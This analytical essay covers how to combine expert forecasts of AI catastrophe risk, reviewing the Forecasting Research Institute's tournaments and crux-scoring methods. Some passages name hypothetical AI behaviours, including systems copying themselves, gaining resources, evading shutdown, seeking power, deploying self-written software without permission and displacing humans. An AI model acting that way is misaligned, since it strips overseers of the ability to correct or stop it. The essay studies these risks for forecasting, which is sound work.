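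Even the skeptics and the concerned group are "not monoliths", according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, because people in each group disagree about which dangers are most likely. The paper leaves identifying the schools of thought within each group to later work. None of these groupings could be used directly as components of a mixture. The best way to define the components would be to describe four or five mechanisms in writing and ask experts what each one implies if it is true.

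### All the camps may be wrong

Statisticians call a problem M-closed if the true model is on the list of candidates. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) distinguishes two other cases. In M-complete problems, someone can conceive of the true model but can't write it down or use it. In M-open problems, nobody can specify it at all. AI risk is surely M-open, since no camp's account is likely to be right in every detail.

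When none of the candidate models is true, Bayesian model averaging can become overconfident. Yao and colleagues give an example in which the data follow a bell curve centred on 3.4, while the eight candidate models are centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. With enough data, the model at 3 gets practically all the weight because it is the closest, and the method then forecasts as if that model were true. If 50 observations average 3.4, the model at 3 is already about 150 times as probable as the model at 4.

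Stacking instead chooses the weights that would have given the blended models the best predictive score on data they hadn't seen. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) recommends it when a language model has written the candidate models, because there is no reason to expect the truth to be among them. The same is true of accounts that people have written.

The two methods can give the same camps very different weights. As an invented example, suppose the skeptics gave each of forty similar questions a 10% chance of resolving "yes", the concerned camp gave each 60%, and 14 of them (35%) resolved "yes".

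| Method | Concerned camp's weight | Forecast for the next question | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian model averaging | 98% | 59% | 19.6% |
| Stacking | 50% | 35% | 10.1% |

The concerned camp's forecasts gave the forty results about 55 times the probability that the skeptics' forecasts did, so Bayes' rule gives that camp nearly all the weight. But both camps were badly wrong, and the equal blend that stacking selects would have predicted the results much better than either.

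Stacking is clearly better for the forty-first question, but the last column is more doubtful. A stacking weight of 50% means only that an equal blend did best on those questions, not that the concerned camp has a 50% chance of being right, and catastrophe is a different kind of question. Stacking also needs a fair number of results, and Yao and colleagues found it unstable in very small samples. *Locking and Quacking* (2023) stacks with a logarithmic pool instead of a linear one, but with incompatible camps that would bring back compromises that neither side believes.

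One reply is that averaging can help even when every model is wrong. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) acknowledges that it seems contradictory to give prior probabilities to models known to be false, but quotes the statistician Edward George's view that an average can come closer to the truth than any single model on the list. For AI risk, the realistic alternative to averaging is often to choose one camp and ignore the other, which would be worse.

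A better safeguard is to add an account called "none of these", with its own weight and deliberately vague predictions. Suppose it starts with a weight of 20%, both camps give some event a 5% chance, and "none of these" gives it 30%. If the event happens, the weight on "none of these" rises to 60%. An ordinary mixture that started with 50% on each camp would have kept those weights and shown no sign of a problem. The risk estimate for "none of these" has to be a guess, but it is an explicit one.

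### Predictions too vague to score

Few researchers have published a probability for a result that would count against their own account. Without such probabilities, Bayes' rule cannot be applied, and a camp can explain any result afterwards.

Organisers can ask for the probabilities in advance, but the camps may turn out to agree. In the 2022 tournament, according to Rosenberg and colleagues, experts and superforecasters often made similar short-term forecasts about AI but still disagreed about extinction. If the concerned camp gives an observation a 60% chance and the skeptics give it 50%, the mixture rises from 10.1% to 11.0% if the observation occurs and falls to 9.0% if it doesn't. Matching the effect of the single observation in the toy example would take about ten independent observations of that strength, all favouring the concerned camp.

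Vagueness also affects a camp's weight in ways that have little to do with whether the camp is right. Yao and colleagues describe a model with an unknown quantity that probably lies between −1 and 1. Allowing it a spread of 100 instead of 10 barely changes the model's predictions after it is fitted to the data, but cuts the model's weight roughly tenfold. A camp that gives a far too wide range for some measurement, to be safe, could lose weight in the same way. Yes-or-no questions avoid most of this problem.

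Evidence will move the weights slowly, as the objection says. But it would still be useful to learn that the camps agree about everything anyone will see before 2030, because then nobody should claim that events in that period have proved one of them right. About a quarter of the root disagreements that Koçak and colleagues found were over forecasts, so the camps should differ on at least some questions.

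### Experts who hold a blend of accounts

Hardly anyone believes one account completely. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, a view in the "tool" cluster, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, a view in the "agent" cluster. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both.

An expert's overall estimate may already allow for the chance that their account is wrong, so an organiser who averages overall estimates can count that doubt twice. Suppose the concerned account, if true, implies a 30% risk. If its supporters give it a two-thirds probability and the skeptics' account one-third, their overall estimate is about 20%. Mixing that 20% equally with the skeptics' 0.12% gives 10.1%, whereas mixing the two accounts equally, at 30% and 0.12%, gives 15.1%.

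Experts who blend two accounts also break the assumption that each camp's estimate stays fixed. An expert who is two-thirds convinced of one account will shift towards the other when the evidence favours it, which changes their camp's estimate.

Organisers can avoid both problems by asking every expert how probable each account is and how high the risk would be if it were true. Leike and Hubinger could then use the same list of accounts and differ only in their weights. Organisers can pool each account's conditional risk estimates logarithmically across everyone who understands the account, including people who reject it. Skeptics may find it hard to estimate risk under assumptions they think are absurd, but a large gap between their estimates and those of the account's supporters would show that the two groups disagree about what the account implies.

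### Arbitrary starting weights

Equal weights are a convention, and someone else could start from 20% or 80%. The table repeats the toy example with those weights.

| Starting weight on the concerned camp | Risk at the start | Risk if the observation occurs | Risk if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4.1% | 12.0% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 17.2% | 6.2% |
| 80% | 16.0% | 19.2% | 12.8% |

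The ratio of the highest figure to the lowest falls from 4 to 1.6 if the observation occurs and rises to 6 if it doesn't. So the usual reply, that evidence washes out the starting weights, is only partly true here. Evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so two people whose odds start 16-fold apart stay 16-fold apart. Their figures converge only when the evidence heavily favors one side, and a few weak observations aren't enough.

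The list of accounts also affects the starting weights. When Yao and colleagues added copies of one of their eight bell curves to the list, Bayesian model averaging gave that curve more and more weight and made worse predictions, while stacking was unaffected. Two nearly identical accounts of AI risk would likewise gain weight from being listed separately. Assigning weight to the parent account first and then dividing it among the versions prevents this, as when splitting the skeptics into the stall and no-drives accounts left their total at 50%.

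The starting weights are judgments about which account is more plausible, so no formula can find the right ones. An organiser could ask informed people outside both camps to make these judgments.

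## The Forecasting Research Institute's attempts to reconcile the two sides

Pooling combines the experts' estimates without reducing their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tried to reduce it by having skeptical and concerned people exchange arguments about AI risk for months and then forecast again. Both times the two groups ended up almost as far apart as they started, but in the second attempt the institute also tested several explanations of why.

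### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered several threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear weapons and disease. According to Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They deliberated in four stages, with incentives for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Rewarding persuasion makes sense for questions about 2100, because nobody can score the answers for decades.

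| Median forecast for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe, a wider category | 12% | 2.13% |

The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for every possible cause of extinction, but the gap was much wider for AI. Karger and colleagues report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion.

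Rosenberg and colleagues quote critics who blamed the tournament itself. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Damien Laird wrote that engagement seemed to fall as the tournament went on.

Peter McCluskey, a participant, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people considered recent progress hype, and he was unprepared to argue with them.

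### How the 2023 project worked

The institute designed its second attempt partly to test these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out who is right. Each side has to describe the other's position fairly, and both agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. A neutral umpire often enforces the rules.

The project ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023, with 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants. All the skeptics had taken part in the tournament and had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the organisers wanted people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers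 and generalist researchers who knew about AI. On both sides, they favoured people who cooperated well and explained their views clearly.

The organisers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, so the gap between them is weak evidence about expert opinion in general. In the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction was about 8 times the superforecasters'. At the start of the 2023 project, the concerned group's median for existential catastrophe was 250 times the skeptics'. The concerned group was probably also less typical than the skeptics. Over half of the tournament's superforecasters would have met the skeptics' limit of 1%, but its median AI expert, at 3% for extinction, was well below the concerned group's minimum of 10%.

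Any of three outcomes counted as an existential catastrophe:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- World output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years.
- The human population stays below one million for at least a million years.

The extinction or collapse had to begin by 2100. This definition leaves out some outcomes that many people would consider catastrophic, such as AI systems taking permanent control but leaving billions of people alive in a working economy.

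The organisers asked participants to spend 3 to 10 hours a week on the project and paid them by the hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours in total, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Most of the discussion took place on a private forum, where moderators started threads on the main points of dispute and stepped in when an exchange became combative.

Each participant also had a one-hour video call every two weeks with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers might change their estimates. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these calls. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They also considered suggestions from a related project in which experts arranged forecasting questions into branching networks (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*).

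The skeptics had extra reading, mainly Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material recommended by Open Philanthropy staff. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk from DeepMind, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Open Philanthropy. The project was therefore a much stronger test of whether arguments for concern persuade skeptics than of whether worried people can be persuaded to worry less.

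### What changed in eight weeks

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log odds. The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell, so the direction of their change depends on which measure is used.

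Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six gave reasons unrelated to the skeptics' arguments: GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than these three had expected. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now looked more feasible.

Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that wouldn't count as one. The third gave no reason. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typo.

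The project had no comparison group that forecast twice without joining the discussions, so nobody can say exactly how much of the small convergence came from the discussions and how much from the news. The participants' explanations suggest that the news mattered at least as much.

Disagreement about whether a few people would survive a disaster doesn't explain the gap either. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. The skeptics' figure is about eight times their final estimate for existential catastrophe, which fits their view that killing everyone is very hard, but the two groups were still 31 percentage points apart.

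Rosenberg and colleagues examine four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might not understand each other's arguments. They might expect different events by 2030, or have different expectations for the more distant future. Or they might differ in their general view of how the world works.

### Whether the groups understood each other

In a survey at the end, participants named the three best arguments for each side. The concerned group's summary of the skeptical case largely matched the skeptics' own. Both groups listed the arguments that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for concern is mostly theoretical, and that people may well keep dangerous systems under control.

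The skeptics' summary of the concerned case was similarly close to the concerned group's own. Both groups mentioned fast progress, the weakness of historical base rates for an unprecedented technology, the technical difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence, and commercial pressure to be careless.

The summaries left out some important points. The skeptics argued that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction, but this was not a main theme in the concerned group's summary of the skeptics' case. Timing turned out to be one of the largest differences between the groups. The skeptics' summary left out the argument that *avoiding* extinction requires many things to go right. Each side thinks the outcome it considers unlikely requires a long chain of events. Lifland's complaint about Carlsmith's six premises was about the same choice of which outcome to treat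 as requiring many steps.

Listing someone's arguments is also a modest test of understanding. The researchers judged the match themselves and didn't directly ask participants whether the other group had understood them, though some volunteered that it hadn't. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics and three were dissatisfied.

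Scott Alexander's complaint was about people who hadn't had time to absorb the case for concern. The skeptics in this project did have time. They spent a median of 80 hours on it, with set reading and access to specialists, and their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. This is good evidence that unfamiliarity wasn't what kept their estimates low. The concerned participants typically spent less than half as long, so the project provides weaker evidence about whether they would have changed their estimates after studying the skeptical case as thoroughly.

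The skeptics' lack of technical expertise is a separate problem. One skeptic, answering a question about the price of computing power, wrote of "operating completely outside of my area of expertise" and invited corrections. Someone who understands an argument about alignment but can't judge its technical premises may reasonably give it little weight. Machine learning researchers who doubt the risk might have defended the low estimates differently, or been easier to persuade.

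### Expectations for events by 2030

If the groups disagree about 2100 because they expect different things by 2030, they should agree about 2100 once they assume the same events by 2030. The groups disagreed, for example, about whether METR or a similar organisation would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median skeptic gave it 1%.

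The groups therefore did expect different things. But when they assumed that the finding had been made, the concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe was 25% and the skeptics' was 1%. That would reduce the ratio between the medians from 250 to 25, though the groups would still be 24 percentage points apart.

Results on the other questions were similar. Even one of the best shared cruxes was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. That five-year difference also does little to explain why the experts' estimate of extinction risk was eight times the superforecasters'.

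Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A skeptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance that it will ever rise to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already averages out to 0.1%. People with very low estimates must therefore expect most evidence to barely change their estimates.

The organisers also asked about only one event at a time, so the project has no forecasts for combinations of events. A skeptic who would raise their estimate to 1% after one alarming discovery might raise it much higher after three. The project tested only a few dozen of the roughly 250 ideas for questions, so better questions may exist. The evidence still counts fairly strongly against the view that the dispute is mainly about the next few years.

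### Expectations for the next thousand years

The groups' estimates were much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and more kinds of harm. Participants estimated the chance that at least one of three things would happen within the next thousand years: AI causes human extinction, misaligned AI halves the population, or AI lowers average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), which accompanied an interview with Karger, highlights the finding that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period.

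The concerned group puts most of this probability before 2100, while the skeptics spread theirs more evenly. Spreading 30% perfectly evenly over a thousand years would put about 2.3% before 2100.

The organisers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the skeptics. Participants didn't necessarily consider this displacement a bad outcome.

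Expectations of slow AI progress explain surprisingly little of that difference. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned group. The skeptics must therefore expect a long delay between AI outperforming people at most intellectual work and AI taking over as the main force in the world. Some of them argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require humans.

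Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main points of difference about the longer term:

- how long it will take AI to become far more capable than humans in all relevant domains
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The groups' totals of 30% and 40% may be close for reasons other than agreement. The total covers outcomes as different as extinction and widespread misery, so the groups could reach similar totals by worrying about different things, as experts A and B did with their shared 20% risk. People with little idea of what the world will be like in the year 3000 may also settle on a moderate number, and many participants stressed that they could not confidently predict the distant future.

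Several skeptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. The two groups may therefore agree more about what to do than their forecasts suggest.

### Different worldviews

The remaining explanation is that the groups started from different assumptions. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from past cases in which a more intelligent species arrived, such as the loss of large mammals on most continents after humans reached them.

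Both groups argued from past cases but disagreed about which ones resemble AI. They also disagreed about how much to trust an argument with many theoretical steps. The concerned group was willing to give such arguments weight, while the skeptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

For each group, the most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether respected people on its own side would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because such a change would indicate surprising new evidence, but they don't rule out social pressure.

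This explanation fits much of what participants wrote, and it resembles the divide between design and emergence that Koçak and colleagues found in podcast interviews. But it is the hardest of the four to test, because the project measured hours, forecasts and dates but had no comparable measure of a worldview. "Worldview" can then become a name for whatever the other explanations leave unexplained.

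The choice of participants also makes the results harder to interpret. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, who earned that title by predicting events a few months or years ahead, where assuming slow change is usually accurate. The concerned participants mostly came through recommendations from a community that takes AI risk seriously. The difference in worldview could therefore partly reflect a difference in profession, and two domain experts among the skeptics are too few to separate the two explanations.

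### Forecasts of risk and views on alignment

Of the four long-term differences, only the one about AI systems' goals is directly about alignment. Someone who expects AI to take over in 2450 expects researchers to have about 400 more years to solve alignment than someone who expects it in 2045. A skeptic could therefore think that alignment needs 200 years of work and still think catastrophe by 2100 is very unlikely.

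One proposed crux was closer to a question about difficulty. It was whether, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about the problem agreed should work. Experts chosen by the concerned team would judge this.

| | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of such a solution by 2030 | 5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 if there is one | 2% | 0.10% |
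| Existential catastrophe by 2100 if there isn't | 23.8% | 0.10% |

The two groups gave the same answer about alignment but very different answers about catastrophe. The concerned group thought solving alignment would remove most of the risk, while the median skeptic thought it would make no difference to it, presumably because the skeptics' low estimates depend on other things, such as the difficulty of killing everyone and the time AI would need to become dangerous.

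These were ten-minute forecasts, so they are weak evidence. The shared 5% also covers only a few years and one kind of solution. Skeptics did say that one reason they expect low risk is that people will probably solve alignment and control, and they may expect engineers to do this by trial and error, without an accepted theory.

But the answers suggest that the groups' views on alignment difficulty may be much closer than their risk estimates of 0.12% and 20%. The project wasn't meant to study disputes about alignment itself, such as the one between Leike and Hubinger.

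### Adversarial collaborations in other sciences

Participants in adversarial collaborations often fail to persuade their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects, mostly in psychology and economics. Roughly 10 scholars (34%) said that they or their opponents had updated their beliefs, 7 (24%) said that nobody had, and 12 (41%) gave answers too complicated to classify.

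None of the scholars said the results fitted their opponent's view better than their own, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their views enough. Scholars more often reported learning under what conditions each theory holds. One arbiter, who had overseen several projects, thought the results tended to show that both sides had been exaggerating.

The sample probably makes adversarial collaboration look more successful than it is. Isch and colleagues wrote to 87 people, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Tetlock, a co-author of the institute's 2023 study, is also a longtime advocate of the method.

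The percentages aren't directly comparable with the institute's results. Excluding the corrected typo, 15 of the institute's 22 participants changed their forecasts, but a scholar who moved from 21% to 18% might well say in a survey that nothing had changed.

A larger difference is that the other projects produced new data. Their members designed a study together, ran it and then had to interpret the same results. The institute's participants in effect completed only the first half of an adversarial collaboration, since they could agree on what to look for but then had to wait until 2030.

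*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes a psychology dispute in which the two camps' confidence converged after they ran joint experiments with methods fixed in advance. This is only one case, but it suggests that the two sides may have failed to converge on AI because they lack decisive evidence, as well as because they are stubborn.

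The kind of compromise that scholars reported is harder to reach on extinction, which is a yes-or-no question. It is easier to imagine for alignment difficulty, because each camp could be right about systems at a different level of capability.

### Later exchanges between AI camps

Other people have since tried to bring the camps together, usually without recording forecasts before and after. Boeree's *Anti-debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy* describes a format in which two opponents debate whether governments should regulate advanced AI, then make the best case for each other's views, attack their own arguments and look for a solution both could accept. The opponents have to do more than summarise the other side, but without before-and-after forecasts nobody can tell how far either person moved.

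A more informative exchange concerned two widely read works from April 2025. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen helped write, describes a rapid path to superintelligence. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. After members of the two teams had debated several times, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* called their biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". Kokotajlo's side expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and to overcome the limits that the other side's forecasts rely on.

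In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the joint statement that followed in Asterisk in November, says that their predictions for the next few years largely overlap but their views of the long run differ greatly. The institute's project had found much the same pattern with different people and a different method, which makes it less likely that the project's 22 participants were unusual.

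In the statement, both teams also agree that alignment is unsolved for current systems and that, on the present path, models will remain misaligned in ways that tests often miss. They want people to treat every system as possibly misaligned and to limit its power accordingly.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect other means of control to help manage the effects of AI even if alignment remains imperfect. *AI 2027* accepts this for weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, so it considers solving alignment extremely important.

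Kapoor and Narayanan are therefore skeptical about how fast AI will transform the world, but they don't share Garriga-Alonso's optimism about alignment. An organiser who sorted experts by their overall level of alarm would put all three in the same camp. The two teams are now working together on measurements that could show early on which team's view of the future is proving right.

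## Finding the questions whose answers would narrow the gap

For each crux in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, each participant estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the risk of existential catastrophe if it was. The organisers used those two numbers and the participant's overall risk estimate to calculate the risk if the answer was no.

Rosenberg and colleagues then scored each crux in two ways. Value of information (VOI) is how much one person can expect to learn about the risk from the answer. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much two people's disagreement should shrink once they both know the answer.

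### Value of information

Both measures need a way to say how far apart two probabilities are. The divergence of a new probability *q* from an old probability *p* is

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

This is how much a forecaster's log score would improve, on average, by switching from *p* to *q* if *q* is right. If U is the catastrophe and C is a "yes" on the crux, then

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

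Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts the risk at 20%. The crux is whether AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. With base-10 logarithms, the numbers are:

| Answer | Chance | Risk afterwards | Divergence from 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 35% | 28% | 0.0080 |
| No | 65% | 15.7% | 0.0027 |

The VOI is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045. To interpret that number, we compare it with the VOI of the best possible question, which is whether AI will cause the catastrophe. Knowing that answer would move the forecaster to 100% or 0%, for a VOI of 0.217. The crux's VOI is therefore 2.1% of the maximum, making it about as informative as the concerned group's best questions.

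The maximum VOI depends on how uncertain someone is to begin with. It is 0.244 for a forecaster at 25% but only 0.0034 for one at 0.1%. By this measure, the typical skeptic would gain less from learning the outcome for certain than the forecaster in the example gains from an ordinary crux. For this reason, Rosenberg and colleagues also report each VOI as a share of the person's own maximum.

They chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a move from 15% to 18%. The formula only partly reflects this view. It still scores the second move about nine times as high as the first, though a measure based on squared differences, like the Brier score, would score it 900 times as high.

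### Value of discrimination

For two people with probabilities *a* and *b*, the disagreement is D(a, b) + D(b, a). VOD is the disagreement now minus the average disagreement after the crux resolves. A positive VOD means the two people should converge, and a negative VOD means they should move further apart.

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives AGI a 99% chance and Bob gives it 1%. They agree that the risk of doom would be 60% with AGI, but Alice thinks it would also be 60% without AGI.

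| | Alice's risk | Bob's risk | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 60% | 1% | 1.281 |
| If AGI arrives | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| If it doesn't | 60% | 0.4% | 1.530 |

The average of the last two rows depends on the probability of AGI, which Alice and Bob disagree about. Rosenberg and colleagues use the logarithmic pool of Alice's and Bob's probabilities, which is 50% here. This makes the average disagreement afterwards 0.765, so the VOD is 1.281 − 0.765, or about 0.52.

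Neither Bob nor Alice believes that 50%. Bob is nearly sure AGI won't arrive, so he expects the disagreement to grow to about 1.52, while Alice expects it to vanish. The VOD is best understood as a compromise between their two predictions of how the disagreement will change.

### Which questions mattered to each group

The table lists each group's five most informative questions that resolve by 2030, in order of median VOI. The percentages are median shares of the maximum. Because the two medians can come from different people, the percentages don't always fall from row to row.

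| Concerned group | Share | Skeptics | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1.15% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% |
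| "ARC Evals": evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | AI changes or heavily influences a democratic election on its own | 0.03% |
| "Evidence of misalignment": nearly the same question, answered in ten minutes instead of an hour | 1.74% | A developer tries to disable a costly system that has sought power | 0.04% |
| "Alignment solution": a theory that most careful thinkers agree should work | 1.51% | An intergovernmental AI safety body includes the US and China | 0.03% |

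Each list begins with a change of mind on the group's own side, but the lists otherwise have nothing in common. Concerned participants trusted the other side's changes of mind more than skeptics did. The median concerned participant valued a change of mind among superforecasters at 0.43% of the maximum, while the median skeptic gave no value to one among alignment researchers. One skeptic explained that if those researchers' arguments were unconvincing now, a later change of mind by the same people shouldn't be convincing either, unless the reasons for it were good.

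The question about lethal technologies ranked high for the skeptics because many of them thought killing everyone would be too hard. It had no value for the median concerned participant.

Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. Six questions had a VOI of zero for the median person in both groups, including whether US economic growth will average 4% a year and whether the government will require tests before AI systems are released. Two more of the six were about instrumental convergence. Both groups considered that idea important, so the wording was probably at fault. One of these two questions required four peer-reviewed demonstrations, which a concerned participant thought would be easy to produce.

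The exact order of the questions is not very reliable. Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new groups of eleven at random from the participants, allowing repeats, to see how much the rankings depended on who took part. The concerned group's top question usually stayed first, but most of the skeptics' ranking below the first few questions looked like noise.

Estimates also changed when participants spent longer on a question. Concerned participants spent ten minutes on a question about two escalating AI disasters and put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if the disasters happened. After an hour on nearly the same question, their median was 17%, which meant the disasters would slightly lower their estimate of the risk instead of substantially raising it.

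### The forecasts closest to alignment

Two of the cruxes sound as if they are about alignment itself. Both groups gave "Alignment solution" a 5% chance, but only the concerned group thought a yes would lower the risk. Their forecasts for the other crux, "Evidence of misalignment", and for its one-hour version were:

| | Group | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
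| Evidence of misalignment (ten minutes) | Concerned | 40% | 20% | 12% |
| | Skeptics | 1% | 0.25% | 0.15% |
| ARC Evals (one hour) | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
| | Skeptics | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |

(These are medians taken separately, so a row's numbers needn't fit together as one person's would.)

The name "Evidence of misalignment" is misleading because the question covers only what a model *can* do, and a perfectly aligned model could have all three abilities. Someone who thinks alignment is easy could therefore give a yes a high probability without being worried by it.

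Even some concerned participants were unsure how to react to a yes. One added ten points to their risk estimate because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Another would have been slightly reassured, because a yes would mean evaluators were good enough to catch the behaviour by 2030. A third couldn't say how the two effects would balance.

### Why the best shared question closes so little

ARC Evals or its ten-minute version was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with a typical pair they call Blake and Yael.

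| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake puts the chance of a yes at 15% and Yael puts it at 31.5%, which gives a logarithmic pool of 22.2%. At that probability, the gap between them should be expected to shrink by 5.35%, or about one percentage point. It would shrink only if the answer were no, which would make Yael less worried. A yes would widen the gap, because Yael would react much more than Blake.

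The figure is low because Yael's two possible estimates, weighted by her own probabilities, must average 22.9%, her starting estimate, and Blake's estimate will hardly move. Yael therefore has no reason to expect the gap in percentage points to shrink.

Blake does expect it to shrink, because he thinks a no is likelier than she does. The amount by which he expects her to move is the difference between their chances of a yes, multiplied by the difference the answer makes to her:

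(31.5% − 15%) × (30.5 − 19.4 points) = 1.8 points

A good shared crux must therefore be a question that the two people disagree about and whose answer would greatly change at least one person's risk estimate. To close nearly all of this gap, Blake and Yael would have to be about 50 points apart on the crux, and its answer would have to change Yael's risk estimate by about 45 points. People who disagreed that sharply about a single event before 2030 would probably have noticed the disagreement early in the argument.

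Skeptics also start too low to expect a large change in their estimates, whereas concerned experts can expect one. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 20%, but a concerned expert at 25% can give up to a 76% chance of one day falling to 1%. A skeptic who expects little change isn't necessarily closed-minded, because they can be ready to jump to 20% on the right evidence and still be almost certain of never seeing it.

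The groups also disagreed about what the skeptics would learn. When Rosenberg and colleagues kept the skeptics' reactions to ARC Evals but used the concerned group's probability of a yes, the median value of information rose about 120-fold.

The question about alignment researchers would drive the groups furthest apart and should widen a typical pair's disagreement by about 10%. In that pair, Riley is at 30% and would fall to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates, or rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire would stay near zero either way. Riley puts the chance of a yes at 20%, which would leave the gap at 30 points on average. The expected gap grows only because Claire puts that chance at 1%, which lowers the pooled probability to about 5% and makes Riley's rise to 33.8% more likely.

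### Where the cruxes stand in late 2026

None of the high-ranking cruxes has clearly resolved yes. "AI writes AI", included below, was in neither group's top five but is relevant to whether AI can take over AI research.

| Crux | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| ARC Evals / Evidence of misalignment | Disputed, and unmet on a strict reading |
| A developer tries to disable a power-seeking system | Disputed, and arguably met |
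| AI writes AI: unasked, an AI writes software that is better at writing AI, and deploys it without permission | Unmet |
| Alignment solution | Open until 2030, with no agreed theory in the statements by Leike, Hubinger and MIRI |
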